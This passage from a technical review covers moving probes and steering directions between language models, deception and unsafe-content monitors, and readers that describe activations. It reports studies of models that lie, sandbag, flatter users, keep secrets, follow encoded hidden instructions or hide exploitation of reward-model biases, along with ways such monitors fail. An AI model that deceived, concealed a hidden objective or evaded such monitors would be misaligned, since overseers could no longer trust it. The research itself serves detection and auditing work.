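For probes, the reported score is the share of the above-chance AUROC of the receiver's own probe that the transferred probe keeps. Chance is 0.5, so if the receiver's own probe scores 0.96 and the transferred one 0.90, the share is 0.40/0.46, or 87%. For steering, the reported score is the effect of the transferred mean difference divided by the effect of the receiver's own.

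| Donor and receiver | Truthfulness, probe | Truthfulness, steering | Sentiment, probe | Sentiment, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama to Qwen | 81% | 64% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama to Gemma | 89% | 44% | 86% | 72% |
| Qwen to Llama | 83% | 54% | 91% | 65% |
| Qwen to Gemma | 88% | 53% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma to Llama | 91% | 62% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma to Qwen | 89% | 69% | 91% | 81% |

Probes kept 81% to 91% of their performance after transfer, and steering kept less in 11 of the 12 comparisons. But Sadeghi and Becker had decided in advance to count 80% or more as strong and less than 50% as weak. By that rule, only the transfer of truthfulness from Llama to Gemma combined a strong probe result with a weak steering result. Two sentiment comparisons were strong on both, and the other nine comparisons were inconclusive, mostly because steering fell between the thresholds. The 12 comparisons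 involve only three models, so one unusual model would affect many of them.

The percentages aren't directly comparable either. AUROC has a ceiling of 1, so a very good probe can lose much of its separation between the groups before its AUROC drops far. If the probe's scores are normally distributed, a probe with an AUROC of 0.97 that loses a third of the distance between the groups still has an AUROC of about 0.90, or 85% of its above-chance performance. When Sadeghi and Becker measured that distance instead, probes kept 65% to 79% of it. They kept more than steering did in nine of the 12 comparisons, and still did better in all six truthfulness comparisons.

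Some of the steering loss may come from the maps. They explained 48% to 70% of the variance in new neutral text but only 13% to 47% in the truthfulness and sentiment texts. The probes still transferred well, so the maps must have preserved the few directions the probes rely on.

Using the wrong rule greatly weakened some transfers. When Sadeghi and Becker moved probes into Gemma with the steering rule, the probes kept −10% to 17% of their performance, compared with 86% to 91% under the probe rule. Gemma's mean differences had almost no steering effect, or a slightly negative one, in Llama or Qwen when moved with the probe rule, but kept 62% to 81% of their effect with the steering rule. In some other pairs, probes moved with the steering rule still kept 62% to 87% of their performance, so a researcher who tested only those pairs might not notice the error.

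A transferred direction can also work without resembling the receiver's own. The sentiment directions from Llama and Qwen had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own mean-difference direction, but kept 72% and 70% of its steering effect. Most of Gemma's mean difference apparently lies along directions that have little to do with sentiment. Someone who compared only the cosines would have wrongly concluded that these transfers had failed.

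### When any push has an effect

Sadeghi and Becker also steered models to answer "I don't know". They used a direction that separated factual questions a model answered correctly at least once in six attempts from those it never answered correctly. The receiver's own direction made it abstain more often on questions where its wrong answers had varied between attempts, by 44 percentage points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. Random directions with the same side effect raised abstention by 7, 9 and 1 points, respectively.

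Llama's direction raised abstention in Qwen by 12 points, 40% of the effect of Qwen's own direction but only 3 points more than a random direction did. Gemma's direction raised it by 24 points, more than a random direction can explain. Almost any disturbance seems to turn some uncertain answers into abstentions, so a steering test needs a random direction as a control even when it also includes the unsteered model.

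### The linear transferability hypothesis

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, suggest that such transfers can work because models trained on the same data with the same tokenizer learn from a common set of features. Each model stores a compressed linear representation of that set. If two models activate the same features with the same strengths, an affine map should approximately convert one model's activations into the other's.

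The argument also has to assume that any common features lost in the donor's compressed view either don't matter in the receiver or can be worked out from the features that remain. Otherwise, the map can't be exact. This limit fits the losses Chen and colleagues found when they joined small models to large ones.

Bello and colleagues tested the hypothesis by moving steering vectors from Gemma-2 2B to 9B. In one example, a transferred vector made the larger model mention dogs in an unrelated passage. They also compared the 9B model's scores on multiple-choice questions when steered by its own vectors and by transferred ones, and found high correlations on most tasks. These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because both sets of scores come from the same model answering the same questions and would correlate perfectly with no steering at all.

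Their comparison of SAE dictionaries is even weaker. They fitted a linear map from the 9B model's 16,384 feature vectors to the 2B model's, and reported an error of about 114, much lower than for random matrices. But the fit pairs features by their position in the list, which is arbitrary when the SAEs are trained separately. If each feature vector has length 1, as is common, the target dictionary has a Frobenius norm of √16,384 = 128. A fit with 3,584 free directions would then leave an error of about 128 × √(1 − 3,584/16,384) = 113 even if the dictionaries were unrelated. The random matrices may have had a higher error only because their entries were larger.

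Bello and colleagues also add the map's offset to each steering vector, although the offset cancels in the derivation. In the two-number example, an offset of (3, 0) would turn the displacement (1, −1) into (5, −0.5) and the opposite displacement into (1, 0.5), so the two would no longer point in opposite directions. Bello and colleagues also note that simultaneous work by Oozeer and colleagues had mixed or negative results with affine maps and relied mainly on non-linear ones. The hypothesis is plausible for related models, but the steering and probing results from other groups support it better than Bello and colleagues' tests do.

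### Transferring a way of reasoning

The directions discussed so far concern a topic, a language or an attitude. Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried to transfer abilities. Their "Master Key Hypothesis" is that an ability corresponds to a direction in a small part of a model's activation space, and that a linear map can transfer that direction to another model.

In one set of experiments, they gave the donor each problem twice, once asking for just the answer and once asking for step-by-step reasoning. They used the average difference in activations as the direction. In another set, they subtracted a base model's activations from those of its post-trained version, which developers had trained further to follow instructions and solve problems. They fitted the maps on unlabelled problems and steered the receiver at every layer. The table shows the percentage of maths problems the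 receiver solved.

| Donor and receiver | Test | Without steering | With transferred direction | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 14B to 7B | MATH | 8.0 | 20.1 | 17.9 when asked to reason |
| Gemma-2 2B to 9B | GSM8K | 3.0 | 60.1 | 66.6 when asked to reason |
| Gemma-2 9B to 2B | GSM8K | 5.8 | 9.5 | 13.3 when asked to reason |
| Qwen3 4B to 14B | AGIEval Math | 61.1 | 71.3 | 67.8 after post-training |
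| Qwen3 14B to 4B | AGIEval Math | 52.3 | 49.5 | 75.6 after post-training |

The last two rows use a direction computed from a different maths dataset. When Balasubramanian and colleagues computed the direction from a few problems in the same test instead, the smaller Qwen3 model improved to 58.9, but the larger one reached only 64.1. Transfer from small to large models generally gave bigger gains than the reverse.

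The Gemma-2 results suggest why. The 2B model solved only 13.3% of the GSM8K problems even when asked to reason, but a direction from it raised the 9B model's score from 3.0% to 60.1%. The larger model could already solve those problems and needed only a prompt or a steering direction to make it write out its reasoning. The direction can't have supplied the ability, because the 2B model barely had it. Balasubramanian and colleagues likewise conclude that their method activates dormant abilities in the receiving model and can't add missing ones.

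A reasoning direction may do little more than change how the model begins its answer. Sinii and colleagues studied a vector trained for the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found that it mainly made the model more likely to begin with "To". Adding that word to the end of each prompt, with no steering, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. Balasubramanian and colleagues found that their steered models also began their answers in fewer ways. A well-chosen opening word, used without steering, is therefore a useful control for a transferred reasoning direction. If the word improves accuracy as much as the direction does, little more than a way to begin the answer may have transferred.

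### What steering adds to a probe

A transferred probe can succeed even if the information it reads is irrelevant to the receiver's task, as tense was in Ravichander and colleagues' models. But a transferred steering direction can work only if it changes something that the receiver's later layers respond to, so one that outperforms random pushes of the same strength provides causal evidence about the receiver.

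That evidence comes from activations that researchers have altered. The receiver may respond to a change that its own processing would never produce, just as stitched networks sometimes give the right label from unusual activations. To find out whether the receiver normally relies on the direction, researchers would have to remove it from ordinary activations and see whether performance drops.

Steering the receiver provides even less evidence about the donor. Researchers usually compute the direction by comparing the donor's activations on two kinds of text, and that comparison finds any consistent difference, whether or not the donor's later layers use it. Once the direction is mapped into the receiver, the receiver may use a difference that the donor doesn't use. So a perfect transfer doesn't show that the donor relied on the direction for its own answers. Showing that would require running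 the same removal test on the donor.

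## Moving detectors of deception and unsafe content between models

Developers can run a probe alongside a chat model to flag dangerous requests or possibly deceptive answers. If they upgrade the model, they may want to move the probe to the new one without labelling new examples. The moved probe has to flag the right cases without too many false alarms. Which signal it relies on matters less, as long as the inputs stay similar.

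Researchers also transfer probes between models to support a scientific claim. If a deception probe from one model works in another, they may conclude that it detects deception in general rather than a quirk of one network. That claim depends on which signal the probe detects, so a high score in the second model can be weak evidence for it.

### Reusing a probe after an upgrade

A probe can stop working even when its model changes only slightly. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then updated the models and ran the unchanged probes on the new activations. Quantization, which stores a model's parameters with fewer bits, lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 0.8% to 3.3% of cases, while fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54%. Probes for personal information were the most fragile, and probes that separate unsafe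 requests from harmless ones that sound alarming were the most stable.

New probes trained on the updated activations recovered most of the lost performance, so the activations still contained the information, but the old probes no longer detected it well. Duan also fitted a map between the old and new activations without using labels, and this repaired all 111 damaged cases in the test. The standard for a repair was lenient, since it required only recovering half of the lost AUROC or bringing the score above 0.70.

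A working detector also needs a threshold, which AUROC does not evaluate. If an update adds the same amount to every score, harmful prompts still rank above harmless ones and AUROC stays the same, but many harmless prompts may cross the threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds that flagged 1% of harmless prompts and kept them fixed while they replaced the model with a newer public version. In the worst case, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in one. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, and none of the 18 probes had failed by Duan's criteria.

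The remedy is simple if the developer has kept some harmless prompts. Running them through the new model and choosing a new threshold brought the false-alarm rate back to its target in all nine comparisons from the first phase of the study. Mapping the activations back to the old model's coordinates was less reliable. With a map fitted by ridge regression, the rate was more than 1.5 times too high or too low in all 27 tests, and with a rotation it was in 13 of them. (These repairs also assume that nobody has trained the model to evade the probe.)

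### Angles to shared anchors

A model from another family has different coordinates altogether, so its developer has to translate the probe. One option is the transfer rule for probes, which needs a separate map for each pair of models. Relative representations, which Moschella and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoid this step. Researchers choose a set of anchor inputs, run them through every model, and describe each new activation by its similarity to the anchors' activations:

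r(x) = [s(**h**(x), **h**(a₁)), …, s(**h**(x), **h**(a_k))]

Here **h**(x) is the activation for input x, a₁ to a_k are the anchors, and s is a measure of similarity or distance, such as the angle between two vectors. Every model produces *k* numbers in the same order, however many dimensions its activations have.

Suppose there are three anchors, and the receiver's activations are the donor's turned by 90 degrees and doubled in length:

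| Input | Donor's activation | Receiver's activation | Angle to the new prompt in both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor 1, a recipe | (1, 0) | (0, 2) | 37° |
| Anchor 2, a weather report | (0, 1) | (−2, 0) | 53° |
| Anchor 3, a crime story | (−0.6, 0.8) | (−1.6, −1.2) | 90° |
| New prompt | (0.8, 0.6) | (−1.2, 1.6) | – |

A probe that reads the first number of the activation gets 0.8 in the donor and −1.2 in the receiver, so it doesn't transfer. A probe trained on the three angles gets 37, 53 and 90 degrees in both models, so it transfers unchanged. Rotation and overall scale don't affect angles, but uneven stretching does, so the angles in two real models match only approximately.

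In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) joined the activations from all of a model's layers into one long vector before measuring the angles, so they did not have to decide which layers correspond between models. In their safety test, six chat models answered prompts from the BeaverTails and Toxic-chat collections. Another model, Llama Guard, labelled each answer as safe or unsafe, and probes learned to predict the label from the answering model's activations, using 600 anchors.

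Two of the models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, have the same number of layers and activations of the same length, so a probe from one can run on the other without conversion. The table compares the AUROC of these raw probes with that of anchored probes.

| Prompts | Donor and receiver | Raw probe | Anchored probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | Llama to Mistral | 0.558 | 0.829 |
| BeaverTails | Mistral to Llama | 0.487 | 0.429 |
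| Toxic-chat | Llama to Mistral | 0.497 | 0.895 |
| Toxic-chat | Mistral to Llama | 0.444 | 0.824 |

The raw probes had an average AUROC of 0.497, no better than guessing. Anchors helped a lot in three of the four cases, but the BeaverTails probe from Mistral still scored only 0.429. That probe also did badly on most of the other models. Mistral gave unsafe answers to 12.2% of the BeaverTails prompts, compared with 2.0% to 6.6% for the others, but AUROC does not depend on how common the positive cases are, so the higher rate cannot explain the failure by itself.

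For each receiver, Bakker and Louizos also picked the donor probe that worked best on the remaining models. These probes averaged 0.864 on BeaverTails and 0.836 on Toxic-chat, compared with 0.949 and 0.875 for anchored probes trained on the receiver itself. The result is useful for reusing probes, but it is more limited as evidence of something general, because Llama Guard judged only the text. A probe could succeed by detecting unsafe text, which any capable language model can probably represent.

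A moved probe can also fail when the receiving model contains the information. In another test, probes used the first 128 tokens of a solution to predict whether a model would get a maths problem right. The probes scored 0.524 when moved to GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, while an anchored probe trained on that model scored 0.787.

Bakker and Louizos checked how much the method depends on matching the anchors correctly. When they completely scrambled the receiver's anchors, AUROC on BeaverTails dropped to 0.524, compared with 0.812 for correctly matched anchors. On Toxic-chat it was 0.582 with scrambled anchors and 0.816 with matched ones. They treat this only as a check of the set-up, since any classifier does badly when its inputs are in the wrong order. In a harder test, they hid the anchors' identities and tried to recover them from the distances between anchors. They matched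 20.7% correctly, compared with 0.16% by chance. Probes that used the recovered matches scored 0.790, compared with 0.832 for the true matches and 0.548 for random ones. The models therefore arrange the anchors in partly similar ways. But the degree of similarity hardly predicted which probes would transfer, with a rank correlation of 0.146 and a confidence interval that included zero, so a developer could not use it to decide whether to trust a moved probe.

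### Closer maps, worse probes

Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, found a similar gap between how well two models line up and how well a probe transfers. They moved probes between six models from four families, using maps fitted on 600 unlabelled sentences. Their main map was a rotation. Ridge regression and neural networks reproduced the receiving model's activations on such sentences more accurately than the rotation did, but probes moved with them did worse, even when these maps were fitted on 20,000 sentences.

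Alpman and Altun trace this to uneven shrinkage. A flexible map reduces its average error by shrinking directions it can't predict well. If the probe depends on one of those directions, the map distorts the probe while improving the overall fit. A rotation can't shrink one direction more than another. Sadeghi and Becker's maps likewise explained little of the variance in truthfulness and sentiment texts but still moved probes well.

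A probe that is less accurate in the donor model can work better after transfer. On TruthfulQA, switching to a probe based on the mean difference between the two classes lowered AUROC in the donor model from 0.93 to 0.87, but raised it after transfer from 0.81 to 0.82.

With the rotation and this simple probe, transfer worked very well when the label depended only on the prompt. On XSTest, which mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that sound similar, moved probes scored 0.97 and the receivers' own probes 0.98. Across four tasks, the method beat Bakker and Louizos's anchors by about 0.19 when both used the simple probe. Still, the practical benefit can be small, because a moved probe did about as well as one trained on at most four labelled examples from the new model on XSTest, 21 on TruthfulQA and 57 on a set of maths problems. Alpman and Altun recommend retraining whenever the original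 labelled texts are available. Moving the probe makes sense if the developer has deleted those texts, can't share them for privacy reasons, or never had them because another company built the probe.

The method did much worse on sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. The label was whether the model changed its answer to agree with the user. Probes trained by logistic regression fell from 0.82 in their own model to 0.62 after transfer, and the simpler probes fell from 0.78 to 0.71. This is partly because models change their answers on different prompts. On a shared set of prompts where the user pushed for a different answer, agreement between models was only 0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the simpler probes, this disagreement accounted for 98% of the loss on the shared prompts, but only 31% across all 300 prompts. The rest came from a poorer match between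 the probe's direction and the receiver's activations.

Deception raises the same problem because one model may lie where another tells the truth. Researchers therefore have to label each model's own answers. If they reuse the donor's labels, a transferred probe could look worse than it is, or it could score well by predicting what the donor would have done.

Moral reasoning gave even weaker results, but the experiment is hard to interpret. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, had models reason about moral scenarios in four steps. A language model then divided 100 points among five ethical theories at each step, and linear probes learned to predict that division from activations. Moving a probe from Llama-3.3-70B to Qwen2.5-72B raised the prediction error, measured by KL divergence, from 0.137 to 0.182, an increase of 32.5%.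 In the other direction, the error rose from 0.123 to 0.182, an increase of 47.6%. The moved probes did worse than a baseline that always predicts the average division for each step, which had an error of 0.159 for Llama and 0.165 for Qwen.

Huang and colleagues conclude that model-specific components dominate. But they tested each probe directly on the other model's activations, which have the same length. Raw probes also failed between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, but using anchors made most of them work. Different coordinates could therefore explain the failure, even if both models represent the ethical theories in the same way.

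### A lie detector in three model families

In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) used relative representations to argue that deception has a "partly universal linear geometry". The study used three models from different families: Qwen2.5-1.5B, Phi-3-mini and SmolLM2-1.7B. Each model answered questions about 24 facts, once honestly and once while lying as part of a fiction game. Nyoma represented each activation by its cosine similarities to the activations from 48 neutral anchor prompts, then trained a probe on one model and tested it on the others. AUROC averaged 0.933 across the six pairs of training and test models, ranging from 0.87 to 0.98.

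This shows that the probe does not depend on a quirk of one network. It doesn't show that the probe detects deception, because all three models got the same kinds of prompts. If lies and honest answers differ in some other way, the difference will be there in every model. Several such explanations could produce a high score:

| Rival explanation | How it could produce the result | Control that would exclude it |
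|---|---|---|
| Prompt template | Lies follow an invitation to a game, honest answers a plain question | Honest answers and lies within the same game |
| Length | Prompts for lies are longer | Naturally worded prompts of equal length |
| Instructed role-play | The probe detects that the model is following an instruction to say something false | Lies that nobody asked for, and harmless fiction |
| False content | The lies are false and the honest answers are true | Honest mistakes |
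| Shared training text | The models learned the same association, such as one between games and false statements, from similar web pages | Models trained on text without that association |

Nyoma acknowledges that a related probe, tested within one model, may have learned the template. To test the claim that probes transfer across model families, Nyoma added a second format, a bluffing game, and tested each probe on the format it was not trained on. When both the format and the model family changed, AUROC averaged 0.821. Nyoma takes this to rule out a template effect, but still calls for a cross-format test of the single-model probe in the paper's conclusion.

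The result makes it unlikely that the probe relies on the exact wording of one prompt. But both formats involve a game in which the model is supposed to say something false, and a probe that only detected such games would also pass the test. Ruling this out would require honest answers that also come from a game. Nyoma used a cooperative version of the bluffing game as a control, but for a different signal.

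Steering results also suggest a link to fiction. Nyoma took the average difference between lying and honest activations in Qwen and added it while the model answered questions honestly. None of eight attempts produced a plausible false answer. Strong steering produced incoherent text in the style of a story, in which Everest became "Snowfall". Subtracting the difference while the model was lying never restored true answers.

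Controlling for length gave mixed results. Nyoma added filler to the honest prompts until they were as long as the prompts for lies. Transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 still worked, scoring 0.87 to 0.90, but transfer involving Phi-3 dropped sharply, in one case from 0.96 to nearly 0. A score near 0 means the detector rated almost every honest answer as more deceptive than the lies, so the filler must have pushed the scores in that direction. Nyoma suspects Phi-3 is unusually sensitive to filler but leaves the question open. Naturally worded prompts of equal length would avoid this problem.

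Shared training text is the hardest explanation to rule out because researchers would have to train new models on different text, as they would for features that recur across models.

### Lies that nobody asked for

Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, tested the role-play explanation within one model, Llama-3.1-70B. One set of prompts instructed the model to be honest or to deceive, while the other gave it an incentive to deceive but no instruction. For the second set, another language model judged whether it had deceived. The table shows the AUROC of probes trained and tested on each kind of deception.

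| Training | Tested on instructed lies | Tested on spontaneous lies |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | 1.000 | 0.918 |
| Spontaneous lies | 0.999 | 0.981 |

The score of 0.918 comes from the combination of token positions that worked best, so it is somewhat optimistic. Still, a probe that detected only obedience to an instruction could not have done this well on spontaneous lies. The directions for instructed and spontaneous lies had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for invented facts and 0.44 for omissions, compared with 0.01 by chance, so they overlap but are far from identical.

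Steering gives some causal support. In scenarios where the model had made something up without being told to, subtracting the direction for instructed lies made 97% of the answers honest, compared with 35% for random directions. The difference is large, although there were few such scenarios.

The overlap between instructed and spontaneous lies did not extend to the type of lie. Luikham also trained probes to sort answers into inventions, omissions and honest answers. The probes trained on instructed lies correctly classified only 16% of spontaneous inventions and 39% of spontaneous omissions, compared with 33% for guessing.

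Both sets of prompts described a scenario and stated the true fact, so they still shared much of their format. Luikham's design would also test universality much better than fiction games do if researchers trained a probe on instructed lies in one model and tested it on spontaneous lies in another.

### Several kinds of lie

A probe may not detect deception in general, even in the model it was trained on. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on role-play scenarios in Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on three other datasets. The probe scored 0.874 and 0.706 on two insider-trading datasets, and 0.606 on one about sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms.

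The same activations contained directions that transferred better. Yoo and Skapars searched the 100 directions along which the role-play activations varied most, and used labels from the test datasets to select between 8 and 15 of them. A probe trained on role-play but restricted to these directions reached about 0.93 on the harder insider-trading set and 0.83 on sandbagging. The directions the original probe relied on most did not transfer, and seemed to encode surface features of the role-play data. Moving the original probe to a new model, even with a perfect map, would preserve its reliance on those features.

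Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, studied a common way to train deception probes. Researchers give a model the same factual statement after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to deceive, then train the probe to detect which instruction the model received. Across 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, the wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.7% for the choice of layer and 2.5% for the choice of facts.

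With the standard wording, the average AUROC over ten deception datasets was 0.689, and the best single alternative wording reached 0.721. Choosing the best wording separately for each dataset gave 0.797, but Natarajan and colleagues made that choice after seeing the test results. Picking the highest of many scores raises the average even if the match between wording and type of lie doesn't matter, so 0.797 is an upper limit. They did find in synthetic tests that matched probes often beat the standard one when the type of deception was known in advance.

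The standard probe scored only 0.374 on one part of MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict what they know. It tended to rate honest answers there as more deceptive than lies. Training the probe with instructions about being dishonest under pressure raised the score to 0.697. Natarajan and colleagues also cite earlier work in which such probes flagged fiction and role-play as deceptive, which would be expected if the probes partly detect the kind of instruction used to train them.

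*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to reconcile the successes and failures. The researchers trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to separate true from false statements of five types, such as definitions, empirical facts and facts about fictional worlds. Each probe worked well on the other types, but all scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies and on "expectation-inverted" lies. In expectation-inverted cases, the prompt asks the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement violates the request and counts as the lie.

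A probe trained on expectation-inverted lies scored about 0.28 on the five ordinary types, which is worse than guessing. The lies in its training data were true statements, so the probe partly learned to flag the truth. With its sign reversed, it would score about 0.72. People could reasonably disagree about whether a true statement can be a lie in this setting, and the example shows how much a deception probe depends on how its makers define deception.

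When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the types together, it worked well on each. They conclude that the model has both general and specific directions for truth, and that a probe trained on one type usually finds a mixture. However, a single direction that works everywhere doesn't prove that there is a single underlying state, because with thousands of dimensions available, a probe can add up several narrow directions that don't interfere with one another. Testing the joint probe on a kind of lie left out of its training would be more informative. Steering also gave little evidence that the model uses the general direction. Specific directions made the model more confident in correct answers, while the general direction made it slightly worse.

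The evidence so far fits several partly overlapping deception signals better than a single signal that every probe detects. Instructed and spontaneous lies share part of a signal in Llama-3.1-70B, but sycophantic lies have a largely separate one in Llama-3.3-70B. A probe's training prompts also strongly affect which signal it detects.

Training can also change how much the signals overlap. In the base version of the 70B Llama model, probes trained on ordinary truths detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74, but probes trained the same way on the chat version reached only 0.62. A truth probe moved from a base model to its chat version may therefore miss more sycophantic lies, even if the map between the two models is accurate.

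## Language models that describe another model's activations

A probe gives a score for one property, which researchers have to choose in advance. To look for something they haven't thought of, they can give the activation to a second language model and have it describe the contents. Researchers usually make this reader model by training a copy of the donor to take activations as input. The reader also contains a lot of general knowledge, so when the activation gives only a vague clue about the topic, it can add plausible details that aren't in the activation.

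### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained readers to answer questions about activations. With a film review, the method works like this:

1. Run the donor on the review and save its activations at one layer.
2. Write a prompt for the oracle with the layer number, one placeholder token per saved activation, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?"
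3. After the oracle's second layer, add each saved activation to the oracle's own activation at the matching placeholder.
4. Let the oracle write its answer.

The addition follows the formula

**h**′ = **h** + ‖**h**‖ **v**/‖**v**‖

where **h** is the oracle's activation at the placeholder and **v** is the donor's activation, rescaled to the same length. If **h** = (3, 4) and **v** = (0, 20), the formula adds (0, 5) and gives (3, 9).

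The training loss is the usual one for language models, the negative log probability of the correct answer. The roughly one million training examples came from three kinds of task: questions about instructions the donor had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and predicting the words just before or after the saved activations. The third kind can use any text without labels, because the answers are words in the text itself.

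Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on models trained to keep a secret. The oracles had learned only from activations of the original models, without this training. In one test, 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B each gave clues to a different secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In another test, a version of Llama-3.3-70B followed hidden instructions that it received in encoded form. The oracle was right 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method.

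The secret word is the more informative test because the secret words were only in the models' parameters, whereas a reader could in principle recover the encoded instructions from the prompt. Simple prompting was also competitive with the oracle, and having the model complete a user's message that began "The secret is" did better on one of the three kinds of secret. Karvonen and colleagues also warn that oracles often guess, because they weren't trained to express uncertainty.

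### Privileged information

An oracle can answer correctly by using the donor's input text, which the activation largely preserves, or by using its own knowledge. Privileged information is the information about the donor that the activation adds to these two sources. Usable-information notation writes this as I_V(Z→Y|X), where Z is the activation, X is the text, Y is a fact about the donor, and the predictors in V have the oracle's knowledge.

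Once the input text is known, an activation gives no further information about the outside world, but it can reveal something about the donor model. Denamganaï (2026) explains in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that this is because an activation depends on the donor's parameters as well as on the text. Someone who knew the parameters could compute the activation from the text and would learn nothing new from it, but anyone else might learn something about the parameters, such as a tendency that fine-tuning introduced.

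In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) checked whether the usual tests of such readers require privileged information. They studied Patchscopes, which inserts an activation into a model without further training, and a reader trained by the method that activation oracles extend. The questions covered facts about something named in the text, such as a country's currency. As a baseline, they gave the same language model the text and the question but no activation. The table gives accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B.

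| Question | Trained reader | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Country a food comes from | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| Athlete's position | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Athlete's sport | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Company behind a product | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| Constellation of a star | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |

The trained reader did better on the two questions about athletes, but on average the activations gave it no advantage. With Ministral-8B, the text-only baseline scored 0.68 and the trained reader 0.61. Li and colleagues also trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from Llama's activations, then gave an ordinary Llama the questions with only the reconstructed text. This setup also averaged 0.64. The trained reader may therefore have been recovering the text and answering from its own knowledge.

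To separate the donor's knowledge from the reader's, Li and colleagues fine-tuned donors on biographies of invented people. The test prompts contained a person's name, and the reader had to state facts such as the person's country or favourite food. At first, the facts fitted stereotypes about each name, and the trained reader identified the country 72% of the time. When Li and colleagues shuffled the facts among the people, the reader's accuracy fell to 3%. Its answers matched the original stereotypes better than they matched the facts the donor had learned. With invented names and invented facts, it scored zero on every question.

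They also ran the reverse test, teaching the invented facts to the reader but not to the donor. The donor's activations therefore held no information about these facts, but the reader still gave the invented answer 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the question. Some of these answers were probably lucky guesses, because each question had at most ten possible answers.

A score of zero doesn't prove that the donor's activations lacked the facts. The donor may not recall someone's favourite food when it reads their name, or the reader may have had too little training. Karvonen and colleagues tested the second possibility with their own version of the shuffled test. An untrained reader was right about 5% of the time, and full training raised this to about 14% for the open models. The reader for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The readers couldn't have got the answers from the text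 or the stereotypes, so they apparently had some access to privileged information. But they missed most of what the donors had learned, since the donors answered over 80% of such questions correctly when asked directly.

### Natural language autoencoders

Activation oracles learn mostly from questions with known answers, and nobody has an answer key for a model's unspoken suspicions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the need for one by training two models together. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes a description of four or five short passages. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. The pair minimises

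L = E‖**h** − R(z)‖²

where **h** is the activation, rescaled to length 1, z is the description and R(z) is the reconstructor's output. The results are usually reported as the share of variance explained, which is 0 for a reconstructor that always returns the average activation and 1 for a perfect one.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions more likely if they lead to accurate reconstructions. The loss does not require the text to be readable, and some early runs produced garbled text while their reconstructions kept improving. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5 and penalised the verbalizer for drifting from that style. The share of variance explained was 0.3 to 0.4 after this first stage and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end of training.

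The researchers tested the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden objective. The model had learned from documents about an invented research paper that reward models, which score answers during training, have certain biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. Further training taught it to exploit these biases and conceal that it was doing so. An AI agent then had to find the root cause of this behavior. It could succeed without seeing any of the training data when it had the autoencoder's descriptions, some of which named the invented research. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help the agent.

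This result is useful for auditors, but it is weaker evidence of privileged information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built the verbalizer from the altered model, so its own parameters already contained the invented research. Li and colleagues' experiments show that a reader can report information from its own parameters even when the donor lacks it. Giving the same verbalizer activations from the original Haiku 3.5 would show how often it mentions reward models anyway.

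### Accurate rebuilding, false descriptions

Descriptions often contain confabulations, which are specific claims with no basis in what the donor processed. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that does not appear in the passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than claims about details. They had expected training to reduce confabulation, because deleting true claims from a description hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the confabulation rate stayed roughly flat during training.

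*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined the four autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in the autoencoders' descriptions were unsupported or contradicted by the text. The descriptions were still informative enough that a language model given only a description could pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. When Lek and colleagues trained new autoencoders by the same method, confabulations and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved.

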